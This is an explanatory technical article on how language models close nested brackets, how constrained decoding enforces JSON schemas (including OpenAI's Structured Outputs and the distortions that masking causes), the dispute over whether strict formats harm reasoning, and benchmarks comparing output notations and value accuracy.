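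If this explanation is right, amplifying the reliable components should fix the errors. Rai and colleagues ranked the attention heads by reliability and multiplied the output of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying only 10 heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0 to about 100 percent on both three and four parentheses. With up to 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100 percent in every case. The only exception was GPT-2 Small on four parentheses, which Rai and colleagues could not explain.

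A change this small could hardly have taught the models anything new, so the result strongly supports the explanation. But it doesn't show that the method would fix brackets in real programs, because the test lines followed the same template as the lines used to rank the heads, with only the numbers changed. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that such artificial data may exaggerate the benefit.

On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, amplifying 20 attention heads raised Llama 2's score from 11.6 to 17.1 percent but changed the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia-6.9b by no more than about half a point. Amplifying as many as 60 heads lowered the scores of those two models by 1 to 1.5 points.

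### Limits on nesting depth

Some limits on nesting apply to any transformer of fixed size, however well it is trained. Ji and colleagues cite a theoretical result from Hahn in 2020, that such networks can't handle Dyck languages of unlimited depth, and one from Yao and colleagues in 2021, that they can when the depth has a fixed limit.

A depth limit makes the task easier because, without one, no fixed amount of memory is enough to store the stack. A full stack of depth D with k bracket types has kᴰ possible contents, so recording it takes D × log₂ k bits. That is 3 bits for the shop's record and 32 bits for Ji and colleagues' hardest strings, which had four bracket types and up to 16 levels.

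Models make mistakes at depths they could handle in theory, because they have seen too few examples that deep. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained tiny two-layer transformers on strings with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. They tested closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their opening brackets and, as in Ji and colleagues' 86 percent figure, compared only the scores of closing brackets. The models were almost always right on new arrangements within 10 levels, but were right only about 75 percent of the time on strings with up to 20 levels.

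These models solved the task slightly differently from Pythia-1B. The first layer computed the depth at each position, and the second found the most recent unmatched bracket by looking for the latest bracket at the current depth. If the training examples are nested at most 10 levels deep, the model is never trained on the depth values it needs at level 15. Deeply nested JSON could cause a similar problem, since it is probably rare in training data.

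### From small models to frontier models

None of these studies examined the internals of a current commercial model. The largest models in the bracket tests had about 7 billion parameters, and Pythia-1B had no post-training to teach it to follow instructions or write tool calls. Its error rates are therefore almost no help in estimating how often GPT or Claude closes a bracket wrongly.

The mechanisms are more likely to carry over to larger transformers. These also add up the contributions of many components and have no built-in stack, so their bracket counts could plausibly fade, or incorrect contributions could outweigh correct ones. Gao and colleagues think that the same circuit patterns may recur in models of different sizes, but their evidence is preliminary. They can't easily check by building a sparse frontier model, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation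 as ordinary models of the same ability.

Even within one model, an explanation can stop working when the input changes. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second attention layer of their tiny models to as few as four dimensions, and the simplified versions made nearly the same predictions as the originals on familiar kinds of strings. On unfamiliar arrangements, the simplified versions often made mistakes that the originals didn't, so a researcher relying on them would have wrongly expected the originals to fail. The five stages in Pythia-1B are also a simplification, and they may not describe how a frontier model writes a long tool call, which is very different from random brackets.

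Developers who need every bracket to match can use constrained decoding, which can rule out a wrong bracket from outside the model, even without a full explanation of how the model closes brackets.

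## Forcing valid JSON: OpenAI's Structured Outputs

Pythia-1B chose the wrong closing bracket about one time in seven. Larger models do far better, but a program that reads their output thousands of times a day needs a guarantee that the output is valid. In August 2024 OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs, a setting that restricts its models to text that fits the developer's schema. It uses constrained decoding, which rules out every token that would break the schema.

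### From prompts to a guarantee

The oldest way to get JSON from a model is to ask for it in the prompt. The developer writes "reply only in JSON", tries to parse the reply, and sends the request again if parsing fails. According to a case study on the JSON Schema website, every retry costs money and takes time, and no number of retries is certain to succeed.

Some failures come from formatting habits that have little to do with the task. *When Correct Isn't Usable* reports that GPT-4o produced no valid JSON under one fixed prompt because it wrapped its answers in Markdown code fences. A more forgiving parser recovered the answers, and 95.7 percent of them were right.

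OpenAI added JSON mode at its 2023 developer conference. It made valid JSON more likely but did not tie the output to a particular schema. Function calling, released in June of that year, let developers supply a schema but did not guarantee that the output would match it. Willison wrote in August 2024 that both usually worked for him, but either could return JSON that didn't match the schema, or text that wasn't JSON. He noted that tools like jsonformer and llama.cpp could already guarantee the format for models with public weights, because they intervened directly in the choice of the next token.

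OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports how often model output matched the schema in the company's own test of complicated schemas. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored below 40 percent. A new version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on complicated schemas, scored 93 percent. Adding constrained decoding raised that to 100 percent.

The last step is the cleanest comparison because only the decoding changed. The jump from under 40 to 93 percent is weaker evidence about schema training, because the two models also differed in many other ways. Even 93 percent is too low for an agent. If each call independently had a 93 percent chance of being valid, all the calls in a ten-call task would be valid only about 48 percent of the time (0.93¹⁰).

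For the shop's cancel_order tool, the developers would add `"strict": true` to the definition. The model could then write only an object with one whole number called order_id. OpenAI listed some exceptions at launch. The model can still refuse a request for safety reasons, and the response then contains a separate refusal message. The output can also hit its length limit before the object is complete. Calls made in parallel might not match their schemas, so OpenAI told developers to turn parallel calls off.

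The number itself can still be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem across 21 models. A whole record can also end up in the wrong place, such as a student under the wrong class, and *Right Values, Wrong Places* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a schema may permit this.

By 2026, other companies offered this setting too. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI through the companies' APIs. All three APIs could enforce a JSON format, but only OpenAI's could also enforce other formats, such as XML. Google had a JSON mode for its Gemini models by mid-2024. Developers who run open-weight models themselves can enforce a format with free software such as vLLM, Outlines or Guidance.

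### From a schema to a list of tokens

To enforce a schema, the software first translates it into a form that it can check one character at a time. For the arguments of cancel_order, a pattern is enough. Leaving out spaces and negative numbers, it looks like this:

```
\{"order_id":(0|[1-9][0-9]*)\}
```

The pattern requires the fixed text at the start, then either a zero or a number that doesn't begin with zero, then a closing bracket. A program can turn any such pattern into a finite automaton, which is a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. Each character moves the automaton to another state or, if no rule fits, stops it. The states for this pattern include the following:

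| Text so far | Characters that can come next |
|---|---|
| nothing | `{` |
| `{` | `"` |
| `{"order_id":` | any digit |
| `{"order_id":0` | `}` |
| `{"order_id":4` | any digit or `}` |
| `{"order_id":4471}` | none |

The automaton remembers only its current state. After 4, 44 or 447 it is in the same state, because the same characters can follow.

But the model picks tokens, and a token can cover several characters. OpenAI gives the example of `{"`, which combines two symbols of the JSON grammar, an opening bracket and a quotation mark. The software therefore has to run every character of a token through the automaton. From the start state, `{"` passes. From the state after 4, `71` passes, but `7,` fails at the comma.

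Repeating this for the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow. In 2023 Willard and Louf, who created Outlines, proposed trying every token from every state once, in advance, and storing the tokens that pass for each state. During generation, the software only has to look up the list for the current state.

The model still computes a probability for every token, as usual. The software then sets the probability of each token that isn't on the list to zero (this is called masking) and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1:

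```
q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) / Zₜ   if xₜ is on the list
q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = 0                          otherwise
```

Here p is the model's own probability, q is the new one, and Zₜ is the total probability the model gave to the tokens on the list. Suppose that after `{"order_id":4471` the model gives `}` a probability of 0.6, a comma 0.3 and another digit 0.1. The mask removes the comma, so Zₜ is 0.7. The probability of `}` rises to about 0.86 and that of the digit to about 0.14. The software picks one of these tokens, moves the automaton to its new state, and runs the model again.

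### Why nesting needs a stack

A finite automaton works for cancel_order because its schema has a fixed depth. OpenAI's announcement includes a recursive schema, which describes a web page in which every component can contain more components of the same kind. A finite automaton doesn't work for this schema because its brackets can nest to any depth.

A finite automaton can't keep track of them, because its fixed set of states can't hold a stack of unlimited depth. OpenAI instead converts the schema into a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves. Software can follow such a grammar with a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton plus a stack. Pythia-1B seems to approximate this kind of stack, but the software's stack stays exact as the text gets longer.

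The stack makes it harder to prepare the token lists in advance. The token `}}` closes two objects, so whether it is valid depends on what is on the stack, and there are too many possible stacks to list. XGrammar, which Dong and colleagues published in 2024, therefore splits the vocabulary. Whether most tokens are valid depends only on the current position in the grammar, so XGrammar checks them beforehand. It checks only the rest, such as `}}`, against the actual stack during generation.

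OpenAI also prepares each schema in advance, which delays the first request that uses it. In 2024 a typical schema took under 10 seconds and a complicated one up to a minute. OpenAI then keeps the result and describes the remaining delay on later requests as minimal. Structured Outputs supports only part of JSON Schema.

Constrained decoding can be much slower with other software. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that small models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long with constrained decoding as with a plain prompt. On a harder set of maths problems, every method took less time than the plain prompt, so the effect on speed depends heavily on the task.

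Geng and colleagues built JSONSchemaBench in 2025 to compare software that forces language models to write valid JSON. According to Singh and colleagues, the benchmark tests six systems on about 10,000 real-world schemas, measuring how many schemas each system can handle and how efficiently it generates output. It doesn't focus on whether the values in that output are correct.

### Masking changes the odds

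Masking acts on only the next token, which can badly distort the model's choice between two valid answers. Suppose the shop's assistant can offer a discount, the schema permits only 10 or 20 percent, and each digit is a token. For the first digit, the model gives 1 a probability of 0.9 and 2 a probability of 0.1. After 1, it gives 0 a probability of only 0.01, because it puts most of the remaining probability on 5, for a discount of 15 percent. After 2, it gives 0 a probability of 0.9.

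Both first digits can begin a valid answer, so the mask allows both, and the software picks 1 nine times out of ten. Only 0 can follow the 1, so the mask removes the 5 and the answer is 10 percent, which the model would almost never have written without the mask.

| Discount | Model's own probability | Share of valid answers | Result with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
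| 20 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 91% | 10% |

If a developer let the model write freely and discarded every invalid discount, the remaining answers would have the shares in the third column, but each valid answer would take about ten attempts. Masking always produces a valid answer on the first attempt but, in this example, reverses the preference.

In general, masking gives a valid string y the probability p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T), where T is its number of tokens. The divisor is 0.01 for "10" and 0.9 for "20", so masking boosts the less likely string more. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with an object that holds a single answer. The combined probability of the permitted tokens never exceeded 0.53 and was almost zero for the first few tokens, so the model had to continue from an opening that it would hardly ever have written without masking.

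Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding in 2024 to correct the distortion. Lee and colleagues describe its aim as sampling valid strings in proportion to the model's own probabilities, as in the third column of the table. To do this exactly, the software would have to weight each first digit by the chance of a valid ending, but a long JSON object has too many possible endings to add up. Park and colleagues therefore approximate the weights by adaptive sampling, which uses earlier attempts to estimate which openings don't lead to a valid string.

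Another, simpler precaution is to state in the prompt that only 10 and 20 percent are possible. The model will then probably assign a low probability to 15, leaving the mask little to remove.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to argue that masking can't make answers worse. As long as the right answer satisfies the schema, masking divides its probability by a number no greater than 1, so the probability can't fall. In the discount example, if 20 is right, masking raises its probability from 9 to 10 percent.

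The proof compares masking with a single attempt without masking, and it counts every invalid answer as wrong. A developer who retries until the output is valid would get 20 about 91 percent of the time, so the proof doesn't show that masking beats retrying. It also assumes that the model has already done its reasoning and that the mask affects only the answer. If the reasoning has to go inside the JSON, Nguyen and colleagues say masking could help or hurt.

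### The case that formats harm reasoning

Models solve many problems better if they write out the steps first. In August 2024, the month OpenAI launched Structured Outputs, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that strict formats interfere with this. They tested five models on four classification tasks and three reasoning tasks. The reasoning tasks included GSM8K and Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names.

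They compared answers in plain text with answers in JSON, XML and YAML, using nine variations of each prompt. Some models also answered in JSON mode, which Tam and colleagues assumed worked by constrained decoding. These are the average scores in percent, with the share of requested JSON that did not parse:

| Model and task | Plain text | JSON on request | Did not parse | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
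| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 0.1 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 0.03 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, GSM8K | 86.5 | 23.4 | 60.1 | not tested |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Last Letter | 57.7 | 56.7 | 3.5 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 22.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 0.2 | 7.6 |

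Tam and colleagues say that parsing errors are not the main cause of the drops in scores, and for GPT-3.5 that is clearly right. But Claude lost 63 points on GSM8K while 60 percent of its JSON didn't parse, so broken syntax could explain nearly all of that loss. It could also explain most of Llama's loss on the same task, where JSON mode did better than a prompt asking for JSON.

The strict format often helped with classification. When choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, Gemini was right 41.6 percent of the time in plain text and 84.9 percent of the time in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevents some mistakes.

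### Why the reasoning field has to come first

The near-zero scores on Last Letter arose, at least for GPT-3.5, because the model answered before reasoning. The JSON had one field for the reasoning and one for the answer, and in JSON mode all of GPT-3.5's responses put the answer first.

One of the GSM8K problems asks for a week's pay at 10 dollars an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that for another 5. A response could take either of these forms:

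```
{"answer": 460, "reason": "40 × 10 = 400, 5 × 12 = 60, 400 + 60 = 460"}
{"reason": "40 × 10 = 400, 5 × 12 = 60, 400 + 60 = 460", "answer": 460}
```

A JSON validator treats the two as equivalent because the order of names in an object has no meaning. But the order matters when a model generates the object, because it predicts each token from the tokens before it. In the second form, the model has already written 400 and 60 before it writes the answer. In the first, it has to produce 460 directly from the question, and the reason it writes afterward can't change the number.

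Developers can plan for this with Structured Outputs. OpenAI's announcement includes a schema for answering whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, with a list of reasoning steps before the answer. Field names may also matter, because the model reads each name just before it writes the value. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) investigates whether their wording works as a hidden instruction.

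Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o mini with Structured Outputs, and most of the loss disappeared. On GSM8K it scored 91.7 percent with Structured Outputs, against 94.6 in plain text and 87.0 in JSON mode. On Last Letter it scored 86.1 percent, three points better than in plain text. The plain-text scores varied by about four points between prompts, so neither difference from plain text is convincing.

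### The reply from the makers of Outlines

The company .txt, which develops Outlines, responded with a detailed rebuttal, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. Kurt examined the data that Tam and colleagues had published and found that they had used different prompts for plain text and JSON mode. One JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 on Last Letter included an instruction to "use the tool" but no description of a tool, no schema and no mention of JSON.

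This is a serious flaw. A model with no hint that it should write JSON gives JSON tokens very little probability, so the mask probably distorts its output far more. Lee and colleagues left masking without such a hint out of their own experiments because it produced incoherent text.

Kurt also objected to Tam and colleagues' use of a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the final answer from each response. He scored one set of Llama's recorded plain-text answers to Last Letter in three ways. A strict search pattern found the right answer in 35 percent of them, Claude in 57 percent, and a more flexible set of patterns in 61 percent.

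He then reran Llama 3 with a better prompt, which showed the JSON format and gave a worked example. On Last Letter, the model scored 73 percent when it wrote JSON freely and 77 percent with constrained decoding. Across all three reasoning tasks, structured output scored 1 to 4 points higher than unstructured output.

The rebuttal makes a strong case that the original study was flawed, but a weaker one that structure improves results. Last Letter has only 150 questions, so a 4-point lead amounts to six questions, which could easily be chance. Kurt tested only one model, and his employer has an obvious interest in the result. Castillo found the criticism of Tam and colleagues compelling, but still concluded in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* that structured outputs can lower a model's scores.

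### The prompt or the mask

When a user requests JSON, the prompt leads the model to write a different kind of text, and the mask then enforces the format. Several later studies don't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the mask.

In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested 11 open models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. On SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, all six post-trained models did worse under constrained decoding. Mistral 7B fell from 81.1 to 73.7 percent. But they chose the best prompt separately for each condition, so the loss may come from the prompt. Their scoring also accepted any output that contained the right words, which favors longer, unconstrained answers. The simple schema had only an answer field, with no room for reasoning.

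Schall and de Melo also conclude that constraints often help models without post-training. On SQuAD, however, only two of these five models improved, and the other three lost between 17 and 34 points.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used statistical methods that separate causation from correlation to test whether output format affects GPT-4o's scores on eight reasoning tasks. Simple comparisons showed gains, losses and no change, but they found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In three of the other five, the wording of the instructions also played a part.

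To test the two causes, Lee and colleagues ran six open-weight models on competition maths, graduate science questions and logic puzzles, first with a prompt that asked for a format and then with the same prompt plus constrained decoding. Averaged over four formats, the prompt lowered scores by 3.9 points compared with free text, and constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. The effect was significant in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and 36 of those showed it with the prompt alone.

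They conclude that the decoder is a minor factor. For JSON on the maths problems, their own figures show a larger one:

| Model | Free text | Change when asked for JSON | Change when also constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4 | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4 | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.5 | −6.3 | −9.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 67.4 | −11.9 | −22.8 |
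| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.2 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.9 | −0.5 | +2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.8 | +1.1 | +3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.3 | +2.1 | +4.7 |

For the six open-weight models, the prompt lowered scores by 6.6 points on average and the mask lowered them by another 4.3, about two-fifths of the total loss. One possible reason for the mask's effect is that mathematical notation uses many backslashes. JSON requires a second backslash before each one, and a mask blocks `\sqrt` if the model omits it. With JSON on the other two tasks, the mask lowered scores by less than 2 points.

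The four commercial models lost almost nothing on these problems, and all four scored slightly higher with the mask than in free text. This doesn't hold for every format. When Lee and colleagues forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its maths score fell by 59.4 points, whereas asking for XML without forcing it lowered the score by only 2.7. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also found that the same structured prompt can greatly harm a weak model without harming a strong one. The losses that Tam and colleagues measured in 2024 are therefore a poor guide to the main commercial models of 2026, but a developer who runs a small open model should still check for them.

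The results of Nguyen and colleagues seem at first to contradict this. They tested open models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters with matched prompts and found that constrained decoding did at least as well as free output, and usually better. On Last Letter, for instance, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 60.7 to 66.1 percent.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the scoring. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if a program couldn't extract it, so a mask that repaired the format also raised the score. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from badly formatted output, so repairing the format raised the score little. The first method is more realistic for a program that needs to parse the output, while the second is better for testing whether the format harms the model's reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues also let the mask use facts about the task, such as the answer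 having exactly four letters, and these brought more consistent gains than the format rules.

### Letting the model reason before the mask applies

All sides agree that it helps to let the model reason in ordinary text and constrain only what comes afterwards. Tam and colleagues made one request for a free answer and a second to convert it into the required format, and the scores nearly matched those for plain text. Lee and colleagues found that a second request recovered most of the loss, as did the hidden reasoning that many newer models write before their visible output. This fits Yuan and colleagues' observation that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons this way, was less sensitive to the output format than GPT-4o.

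A second request takes time and nearly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both free writing and constrained JSON in a single response. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, such as the one that normally ends a response, and the software then switches on the mask for the final JSON. In the group's later experiments, this added fewer than 15 tokens per response.

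## Choice of format and correctness of values: the Structured Output Benchmark

A mask can make a model's output follow a format, but the developer still has to choose the format, and the mask doesn't check whether the values are correct.

### One table in four notations

Suppose the shop wants a list of three orders. CSV needs only four short lines:

```
order_id,item,status
4471,lamp,packed
4482,desk,shipped
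4490,chair,packed
```

In JSON, every row repeats the column names:

```
{
  "orders": [
    {"order_id": 4471, "item": "lamp", "status": "packed"},
    {"order_id": 4482, "item": "desk", "status": "shipped"},
    {"order_id": 4490, "item": "chair", "status": "packed"}
  ]
}
```

XML writes each name twice per row, in an opening and a closing tag:

```
<orders>
  <order><order_id>4471</order_id><item>lamp</item><status>packed</status></order>
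  <order><order_id>4482</order_id><item>desk</item><status>shipped</status></order>
  <order><order_id>4490</order_id><item>chair</item><status>packed</status></order>
</orders>
```

TOON (Token-Oriented Object Notation) appeared in 2025 as a shorter notation for data that language models read or write. Its first line gives the name of the list, the number of rows and the column names, and the rows follow much as in CSV:

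```
orders[3]{order_id,item,status}:
  4471,lamp,packed
  4482,desk,shipped
  4490,chair,packed
```

These are the lengths in characters, including line breaks. The last column gives the number of characters added by another row like the one for the chair, again without optional spaces.

| Notation | As printed | Without optional spaces and line breaks | One more row |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSV | 73 | 73 | 18 |
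| TOON | 91 | 91 | 20 |
| JSON | 202 | 164 | 51 |
| XML | 269 | 259 | 81 |

A developer can shorten JSON and XML without switching to another format. XML with attributes instead of inner elements takes 175 characters. JSON that lists the column names once and then writes each row as a plain array takes 122. This achieves more than half of TOON's saving with a notation that every model has already been trained on.

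TOON is also awkward for a model that writes from left to right, because the model has to write the row count, such as `[3]`, before any of the rows, much as GPT-3.5 had to give an answer before its reasoning. If the model then writes four rows, a strict parser can reject the list.

### Eighteen formats and a new one

Character counts don't show how often a model gets a notation right. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *StructEval*, tested 11 models, all now dated, on 18 formats. Some of their 2,035 examples ask for a file that fits a description in English, and others ask the model to convert a file from one format to another. For text formats such as JSON, CSV and YAML, the score is:

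```
score = 0.2 × (1 if the output parses, otherwise 0)
      + 0.8 × (share of the required elements found)
```

For formats that a program draws on screen, such as HTML and SVG, 70 percent of the score comes from a second model that checks the picture against a list of questions and answers.

The best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, averaged 75.58 out of 100. Every model scored above 95 when writing Markdown or HTML from a description, and below 50 when writing Mermaid, a notation for diagrams, or converting plotting code into TikZ, a drawing language for LaTeX. This fits the idea that models do best in the formats they have seen most often, since HTML was the largest language in The Stack, but drawing a diagram in code is also harder than tagging a page.

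Models lose some points because of flaws in the test. Human reviewers checked 397 of the picture questions and judged about 11 percent unfair, for instance because the picture alone did not determine the answer. The scoring for text formats also does little to check whether values are correct. In Jiang and colleagues' sample JSON task, the rules only check that fields such as the title exist, so a wrong title would still earn full marks.

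*Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* (Masciari, Orlando and colleagues, 2026) used the same scoring for text formats to compare TOON with JSON, XML and YAML on eight open-weight models. The models had not learned TOON in training, so the prompt explained it. In each comparison, the model answered each of 50 tasks once in the older format and once in TOON.

TOON used 26 percent fewer tokens than JSON, 49 percent fewer than XML and 15 percent fewer than YAML. However, only 63 percent of the TOON answers parsed, compared with 99 percent of the JSON answers. If a developer retried until the output parsed, and each attempt had the same chance of success, a usable answer would take on average about 346 tokens in TOON and 299 in JSON.

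The average hides large differences between models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | JSON score | TOON score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.779 | 0.045 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.769 | 0.334 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.848 | 0.435 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.875 | 0.278 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.862 | 0.793 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.871 | 0.569 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.808 | 0.819 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.910 | 0.834 |

Llama 3.3 70B wrote TOON about as well as JSON, so a large model can pick up a new notation from instructions alone. Size is only part of the explanation, because gpt-oss-20b did much better than the larger Gemma 3 27B.

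XML did badly for a different reason. It parsed 98.5 percent of the time, but its average score was only 0.563 because less than half of the required elements were in the places covered by the rules. XML allows the same fact to go in an attribute or an inner element, and some models may have used the one the rule didn't cover.

Masciari and colleagues also report that TOON cut estimated carbon emissions by 83 percent compared with JSON. That is hard to believe, because TOON used only 26 percent fewer tokens and the models took slightly longer to write the answers, 10.0 seconds instead of 9.7.

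Their token counts exclude the prompt, which needs extra tokens to explain TOON. Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, calls these extra tokens a "prompt tax" and found that they often reduced TOON's advantage in shorter contexts. Plain JSON was the most accurate option in that test, even compared with JSON under constrained decoding. The constrained JSON used the fewest tokens and, for simple structures, was shorter even than TOON, perhaps because the mask excluded optional spaces and line breaks.

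The notation seems to matter less when a model only has to read it. *Notation Matters* (2026) describes an experiment by McMillan with 9,649 trials, in which 11 models wrote database queries from input in YAML, Markdown, JSON or TOON. The notation made no significant difference overall (χ² = 2.45, p = 0.484). If it had no effect, chance would still produce differences at least this large nearly half the time. Accuracy for individual models changed by between −7.7 and +2.7 percent, though.

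It therefore seems reasonable to send a model data in a compact notation and ask it to reply in JSON. I am less confident about long tables, because finding one cell among thousands is a different task from writing a query.

### Code inside JSON strings

JSON has a particular weakness when a value contains program code. Inside a JSON string, a backslash begins an escape code. For example, `\n` means a line break, `\"` a quotation mark and `\\` a single backslash. Program code has backslashes of its own, which need doubling just as those in mathematical notation do. Take this line of Python, which prints two words on separate lines:

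```
print("packed\nshipped")
```

As a JSON value, it has to look like this:

```
{"code": "print(\"packed\\nshipped\")"}
```

If the model omits the backslash before a quotation mark, the string ends early and the JSON doesn't parse. If it writes `\n` with one backslash instead of two, the JSON is valid, but the parser turns `\n` into a real line break inside the Python string, and Python rejects the program.

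In the search pattern `\bcancel\b`, each `\b` marks the edge of a word. If a model writes this pattern in a JSON string with single backslashes, the parser reads each `\b` as a backspace character, so the program runs normally and finds nothing.

A mask prevents only some of these mistakes. It blocks `\d`, which JSON does not define, but allows `\n`, `\b` and `\f`, which are legal. It would therefore allow LaTeX's `\frac` with a single backslash.

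Developers can avoid the problem by keeping code out of the JSON. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) had four open-weight models turn English questions about Java programs into queries in CPGQL, a specialised query language. In one version, the model wrote the query itself. In another, it filled in a small JSON form with fields such as the type of query and the method to search, and an ordinary program wrote the query from the form.

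With the form, the share of correct results rose from 30 to 55 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and from 43 to 58 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B. Two small models gained only 3 to 5 points, because their answers often didn't fit the schema. Only 53 percent of one's attempts and 65 percent of the other's ran. The test had just 20 questions, and Narasimhan made sure the form could express all of them. A model that writes its own queries would have an advantage on questions the form couldn't express.

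### What the benchmark measures

For the Structured Output Benchmark, Singh and colleagues gave 21 models a text, a question and a JSON schema, and compared each answer with a key. The main part has 5,000 records based on Wikipedia paragraphs. Another 209 come from page images and 115 from recorded meetings. The models received the pages as text extracted by recognition software and the meetings as written transcripts, so the test measures how well a model picks out information rather than how well it processes images or audio. The meeting transcripts average about 7,400 tokens, compared with 900 for the Wikipedia texts and 500 for the pages.

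These are the measures that matter most here:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| JSON pass rate | Share of answers that parse, consist of an object or array, and satisfy the schema |
| Value accuracy | Share of the values in the key that the answer gives exactly, in the same position |
| Perfect response | Share of answers that match the key in every value, whatever the order of names |

One of their examples has this key:

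```
{"name": "Hal Ashby", "nationality": "American", "is_alive": false}
```

If a model answers "United States" instead of "American", its answer passes the schema check but has only two of three values right, so it doesn't count as perfect. An answer that breaks the schema gets zero for value accuracy, no matter how many of its values are right.

The table shows seven of the models, in percent. More complex schemas count for more in these averages.

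| Model | Wikipedia: valid | Values right | Pages: valid | Values right | Meetings: valid | Values right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2 | 83.0 | 84.9 | 57.5 | 90.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 92.0 | 54.6 | 86.9 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.3 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 55.9 | 86.0 | 23.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4 | 80.9 | 88.7 | 46.6 | 95.6 | 20.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 79.8 | 99.5 | 67.2 | 77.3 | 17.8 |
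| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 52.6 | 91.3 | 18.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 85.8 | 69.3 | 74.6 | 42.7 | 53.9 | 8.8 |

The best value accuracy was 83.0 percent on Wikipedia, 67.2 percent on pages and 23.7 percent on meetings, each from a different model. On Wikipedia, nearly all of GPT-5.4's answers were valid, but only 48.6 percent were perfect. No model got more than 0.9 percent of the meeting records perfect.

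For one record, a model had to list a musician's occupations. The source supports "country music artist" and "composer", but the model wrote "American country music artist" and "composer". The answer is a list of strings, as the schema requires, so it passes every check, including the ones that a mask enforces. In a meeting about a new product, the participants described the target market as 15 to 35 years old, but a model wrote "25 to 35", which a marketing database would also accept.

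### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

The exact matching that catches "25 to 35" also rejects many good answers. It marks "First of December" wrong when the key has "December 1st", and marks a book number wrong when the model omits the "ISBN" prefix. A list in a different order also loses points, even when the order doesn't matter.

Exact matching affects the meetings most, because their answer keys contain phrases that the speakers may not have used. One key gives a participant's task as "Write baseline for prototype", so a model that writes "Write the baseline for the prototype" scores zero for that value. Singh and colleagues also report a measure that gives partial credit for shared words. By that measure, the best score on meetings is 46.4 percent, nearly double the best exact-match score. On Wikipedia, the best score rises only from 83.0 to 88.7 percent.

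On the Wikipedia records, the benchmark also gives an answer zero for value accuracy if its structure overlaps with the key's by less than 95 percent. It measures overlap with an F1 score, which combines how much of the key the answer covers and how much of the answer is in the key. If the key has six values and the answer has those six plus an extra list item, the overlap is 92 percent and all six correct values count as wrong. The claim that even the best model gets at least 17 percent of the values wrong therefore overstates the problem somewhat.

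The answer keys are not entirely independent of the models either. Human reviewers wrote them with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the first drafts for the Wikipedia records. With exact matching, a model scores higher if it words its answers the way the key does. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on meetings, though that could be a coincidence. Spot checks also suggest that about 3 percent of the Wikipedia keys still have errors.

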